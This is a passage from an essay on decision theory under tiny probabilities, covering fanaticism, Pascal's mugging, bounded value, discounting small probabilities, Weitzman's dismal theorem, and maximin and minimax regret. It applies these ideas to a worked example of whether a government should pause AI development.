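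Philosophers call a rule fanatical if a tiny probability of a large enough stake can outweigh any certain, modest good. When *k* is 0, the formula is fanatical, because for any probability above zero, some value of *V* justifies a pause.

### A pause that also puts the future at risk

The threshold stops falling if the pause itself might cause the loss of *V*, as in the original worked example, where *k* was 0.02. The table shows the threshold for three values of *k*.

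| Value at stake | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.001 | *k* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 15.5% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.65% | 10.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015% | 0.5015% | 10.0015% |

As *V* grows, the loss from delay becomes negligible and *V* cancels from the rest of the formula, so the threshold approaches *k*/(*dr*), which is 10% in the last column. A pause is then worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds, and that comparison doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future.

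An enormous stake therefore makes ordinary costs almost irrelevant, though it doesn't always favour caution. Suppose the cost of delay rises from 3 to 30. If *V* is 100, the pause becomes a mistake even for someone certain that alignment is hard. If *V* is 1,000,000 and *k* is 0.02, the threshold rises only from 10.0015% to 10.015%. People who would die while waiting for new medicines could reasonably object that their interests barely affect the decision.

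*V* may also depend on a small probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity's future is worth 100 million, and otherwise it is worth 100. The expected stake is then about a million, nearly all of it from the 1% chance.

### Astronomical gains from speed

Supporters of fast development can appeal to the distant future too. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could support an enormous population living happy lives across the accessible universe. Every year of delay in developing it and settling space means some of those lives never happen, and on plausible assumptions the loss is extremely large.

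Yet Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximise the probability that colonisation eventually happens rather than its speed. For example, if civilisation would last a billion years and every year would be equally good, a one-year delay would lose only a billionth of the total. With *k* at 0, a one-year pause that removes a quarter of the risk would be worthwhile if the probability of a hard world were above 1 in 200 million.

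The case for speed is stronger if advanced AI would protect humanity from other dangers. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation during a one-year pause, *k* is 0.001 and the threshold cannot fall below 0.5%. If the chance is 5%, the threshold cannot fall below 25%. Someone who cares only about the long-term future can therefore favour either act, depending on their estimates of the risks.

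### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue, is the best-known example of a decision dominated by a tiny probability. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. The problem and its name come from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents. The mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead. Pascal refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver such a large sum.

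The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal gets into trouble because he values every extra happy day equally, without limit, and because the probability he gives to the promise being kept doesn't fall as the promise grows. His reply to the offer of 2,000 times the money suggests one defence: if a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be kept, making it larger never improves the deal.

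This defence is less helpful for AI. A mugger can choose how much to promise, and an extravagant promise is a reason for doubt. The number of people who might live in the future is little evidence about whether alignment is hard. We can still reasonably be suspicious of anyone who keeps raising their estimate of *V* until it supports the policy they already favoured.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

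Fanaticism is difficult to avoid altogether. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

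Every theory of how to value such gambles must therefore have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, meaning that it recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It is timid, meaning that in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- It is non-transitive, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

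Beckstead and Thomas say little about the last option and concentrate on the costs of the other two.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* recommends accepting the fanatical conclusion. In his main example, a donor has $2,000, which could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson gives this intuition little weight because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

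These mistakes are a good reason not to dismiss a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Wilkinson admits that someone could escape the argument from a chain of exchanges by rejecting one of the exchanges, so he gives other arguments, including one about scale. Suppose a person would give up saving one life for certain to get a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some sufficiently large number, but would not give up saving 1,000 lives for certain to get the same chance of saving any number. If we multiply the numbers of lives in the first choice by 1,000, the person now refuses the gamble. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent, since the odds and the proportions are the same.

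The person could avoid the inconsistency by refusing to give up even one life. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Putting a limit on value

The most common way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how good an outcome can be. If *V* could never exceed 10,000, the threshold in the example could not fall below 0.15%, even with *k* at 0. Jones's earlier model has a cap of this kind when the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, because welfare in any one year of life cannot exceed a ceiling. But this ceiling does not limit the number of people, so *V* could still grow with the population.

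A limit on total value can make a choice, such as a government's choice of AI policy, depend on events that the chooser cannot affect. Suppose an outcome with a total value of *x* counts as *x*/(*x* + 100), which never reaches 1. A certain gain of 10 then counts as 0.091, and a 5% chance of gaining 100,000 counts as 0.050, so the certain gain is better. Now suppose we learn that people in ancient Egypt had much better lives than we thought, which adds 1,000 to the value of every outcome. The certain gain now adds only 0.0008, while the gamble adds 0.0045, so the gamble is better.

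Some scales with an upper limit avoid this reversal. But Beckstead and Thomas show that, as long as good lives elsewhere count towards the total, every timid theory makes some choices depend on events they do not affect. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a related argument against more recent objections by Russell and Goodsell.

An upper limit can also produce extreme caution at ordinary odds. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, a fair coin gives a person a very long happy life on heads or an hour of misery on tails. Extending the happy life from 10¹⁰ years to 10⁸⁰ years would hardly matter if 10¹⁰ years were already close to the limit. One extra second of misery could then outweigh all the additional happy years.

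A limit does not rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot exclude a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was as good as recorded, the world is already close to the maximum and further improvements count for almost nothing. The government might therefore do better with a policy that helps a few people if the theory is true than with one that helps everyone if it is false, even though the theory is unlikely.

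### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up poor and close to death for no good reason, as in Pascal's mugging. One of his arguments is that people live only once. A gambler who could repeat a bet with a tiny chance of winning indefinitely would eventually win, but a person who takes it only a few times will almost certainly lose.

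Wilkinson replies that this matters less for moral decisions, because the fate of the world depends on many people's choices. If everyone takes worthwhile long shots, some will succeed. This reply is convincing for many independent projects, such as searches for different cures, but weaker for extinction. People trying to prevent the same catastrophe either all survive or all die, and successes elsewhere cannot make up for extinction.

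Nick Smith gives another argument for ignoring tiny probabilities, based on the fact that people cannot calculate with perfect precision. He argues that since people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, a realistic rule should also let them ignore outcomes with a probability slightly above zero. Wilkinson objects that the new cutoff would need its own margin of error, and so would each later cutoff, until people could ignore every outcome.

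Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes several problems with ignoring improbable possibilities. One is that the decision can depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a government ignores anything with a probability below 1 in 10,000 and thinks the chance that alignment is hard is 1 in 1,000. If officials list 20 equally likely reasons why alignment might be hard, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. They would ignore all 20 and conclude that alignment is certain to be easy.

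People who follow such a rule are also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the cutoff. A company with a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would spend nothing to reduce it to 1 in 2 billion. The rule ignores how bad an excluded outcome would be, so the company would treat a small risk of extinction the same as an equally small risk of a minor accident.

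Beckstead and Thomas offer an improved version called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends of the ranking, except to break ties. An outcome falls in the bad end if the total probability of getting something at least as bad is below the cutoff. This rule would add up the probabilities of the 20 reasons for a hard world, because they all lead to the same catastrophe.

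The improved rule still gives strange results near the cutoff. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives were just below the cutoff and the chance of creating one life were just above it, the rule would rank the first option no higher than the second. The rule also allows fanaticism above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, someone following the rule would give up any certain good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

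According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. He thinks agencies should not dismiss a catastrophic risk merely because it is below an arbitrary cutoff. But he also warns them not to rely only on the numbers when a calculation depends on a low probability of an enormous loss.

### Weighting risks and leaving options open

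Risk aversion, as modelled by Buchak's risk-weighted rule, does not by itself prevent recklessness. Suppose a person weights a prize by the square of its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of the prize then has a weight of one in a trillion, but the person still prefers that chance to a certain good if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule avoids recklessness only if utility has an upper limit, in which case the limit, rather than risk aversion, prevents it.

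This rule makes the problem worse for AI, because the tiny probability is of a loss and risk-averse people give losses extra weight. When *k* is 0 and *V* is 1,000,000, using squared probabilities lowers the threshold for a pause from 0.0015% to about 0.00075%.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a more permissive position. According to the forum post *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks people who doubt fanaticism should accept incomplete preferences, which don't always rank a long shot against a certain good. When the two are unranked, a person could choose either. E-admissibility similarly permitted both acts when the range of probabilities included the break-even point, and both approaches leave a government without a recommendation in such cases.

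Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. The St Petersburg gamble, a traditional puzzle, offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Every prize is finite, so someone who maximizes expected value would want to exchange any prize they won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar puzzle arises for any reckless theory, even one that does not use expected value.

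Recklessness also gives infinite prizes priority over finite ones. A person who would exchange any certain good for a tiny chance of a large finite prize should be at least as willing to exchange it for a tiny chance of an infinite one. Any chance that a particular AI policy would lead to infinitely many happy lives would then outweigh every finite consideration. Nobody has found a way to avoid this conclusion without serious drawbacks, so it matters whether the choice about AI depends on tiny probabilities.

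### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people do not know enough about the climate to put narrow limits on the possible damage. Learning from evidence does not fully solve this, because uncertainty about the basic structure of the system leaves a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme damage falls slowly as the damage increases.

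Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", society's expected loss can then be indefinitely large. The St Petersburg gamble shows how this can happen if we treat its prizes as losses. There is a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, and so on, so the expected loss is infinite. If the chances of those same losses were 1/4, 1/16 and so on, the tail would be thinner and the expected loss would be 1.

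Nordhaus (2010) accepted that ordinary cost–benefit analysis cannot handle an indefinitely large expected loss. But he stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and how risk-averse society is. Weitzman had already responded to Nordhaus's earlier criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009).

A limit on the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. In the fat-tailed example, if no loss could exceed 1,024, the expected loss would be 11. Raising the limit roughly a thousandfold, to about a million, would less than double the expected loss, to 21, because larger losses are less probable. But in the break-even formula, the probability stays the same as *V* grows, so the expected loss rises in proportion to *V*.

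If the expected value of *V* were infinite, both fast development and a pause would put an infinite amount at risk, so a government could not use expected value to choose between them. It could still compare their chances of catastrophe, as it would with a very large finite stake.

### Are the probabilities for AI tiny?

Many experts do not think the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. Their median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, which is a quadrillion times higher than the probability Pascal gives, in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, to the mugger having magical powers and keeping his word.

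Suppose the 10% is the chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the worked example with *k* at 0.02, a pause has the higher expected value if this chance is above 20% when *V* is 100, and above 8% when *V* is extremely large. Including future people would lower the threshold from 20% to 8%, which could persuade someone at the median to support a pause. Even people who reject fanaticism routinely take precautions against dangers with an 8% probability.

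The charge is more serious when someone uses the distant future to persuade a sceptic. LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. If his estimate were just below that figure, with *V* at 1,000,000 and *k* at 0, he should support a pause, because the threshold would be only 0.0012%. He could reasonably reply that a pause is at least as likely to cause some other disaster.

Some precautions might be justifiable without appealing to future people. By Price's estimate, commercial aviation has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. A 0.01% chance is a thousand times higher. But exceeding this limit would not show that any particular precaution is worth taking.

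Very low estimates may also be unreliable. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Price recounts that when the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers afterwards, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Someone who is 99% confident in an argument that the chance of a hard world is one in a million should ask what they would believe if the argument were wrong. If they would then put the chance at 10%, their overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the argument implies. Justifying a tiny probability therefore requires extremely good evidence. This reasoning doesn't support the mugger's argument, because Pascal has no reason to think that magical powers would be fairly probable if his first estimate were wrong.

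### Small chances of making a difference

The danger may be substantial even though one person, one safety grant or one minor law has only a tiny chance of preventing it. For decisions at this scale, the relevant probability is the chance that the action changes the outcome.

Suppose that 10,000 researchers together would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. On average, each would lower it by 1 in 200,000. If all of them ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, none would have a reason to do the work, although together they would remove a quarter of the risk.

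The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work of this kind to voting in an election. One vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but few people would call voting fanatical. The comparison works when many small efforts add up to a large effect. It doesn't apply to the mugger, whose promise would be just as doubtful if a million people gave him their wallets.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also draw a comparison with wearing a seat belt or helmet to avoid a very small risk. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that these precautions are not fanatical, but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. People wear seat belts to reduce an overall risk, with only minor inconvenience. Giving up a career for a one-in-a-million chance of success is a much greater sacrifice.

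Even so, small chances can justify considerable effort even if we don't count future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 it received. At that price, $100,000 would save about 27 lives. Spending the same $100,000 on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 300 million.

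Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure that it is positive. A safety grant might also help a company build more capable models, and a badly written law might drive development abroad. Suppose a law has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 1 in 5 million, which would save 1,600 lives in expectation. If the two probabilities were swapped, the law would be expected to cause 1,600 deaths.

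Present evidence is far too weak to distinguish 51% from 49%. For many individual AI policies, this is a stronger objection than that the effect is small, because it applies even to someone who accepts fanaticism.

Others can also exploit people who act on any positive probability estimate. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub suggests that a descendant of Pascal buy him a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, so he needs no magical powers.

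Small probabilities can still matter. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* presents the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that the far future can remain very important even to people who ignore tiny probabilities. For AI, whether the probabilities are tiny depends largely on whether people evaluate one effort alone or the whole programme it belongs to. A government choosing whether to pause is deciding about the whole programme. In the worked example, if the probability of a hard world is 30%, a pause removes 6 percentage points of risk and adds 2, and neither number is tiny.

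### Why maximin and minimax regret are more extreme

Maximin is more extreme than even fanatical expected value, although some people may turn to a rule without probabilities because they distrust calculations with tiny ones. Under expected value, a less probable danger must have higher stakes to justify the same precaution. In the running table, if the probability of a hard world were one in a billion, a pause would have to gain about 20 billion points in that world to make up for the 20 it loses in an easy one. Under maximin, a gain of one point in the hard world would be enough to justify the pause.

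Maximin therefore resembles the obsession with infinity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, in which a person settles for a finite prize only if there is definitive evidence that an infinite one is impossible. A person who follows maximin gives up the pause only if there is proof that alignment cannot be hard, unless the pause could end just as badly.

Minimax regret also does not depend on how improbable a state is, but it depends on the size of the stake. When the worked example listed final outcomes, a 2% risk that the pause itself would cause a catastrophe was enough for the rule to select speed. With *V* at 1,000,000, it would select speed even if that risk were one in a trillion.

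Under minimax regret, whoever can describe the largest stake can therefore control the choice. A supporter of speed might add a state in which a one-year delay loses a billion points because a rare chance to settle other galaxies disappears. An opponent could respond with a state in which haste loses 10 billion. Under expected value, each would have to argue that their state was probable enough to matter, but under minimax regret they only need to get it onto the list. This makes minimax regret easier to exploit than expected value is in Pascal's mugging, where the mugger has to promise more as Pascal's doubts increase.
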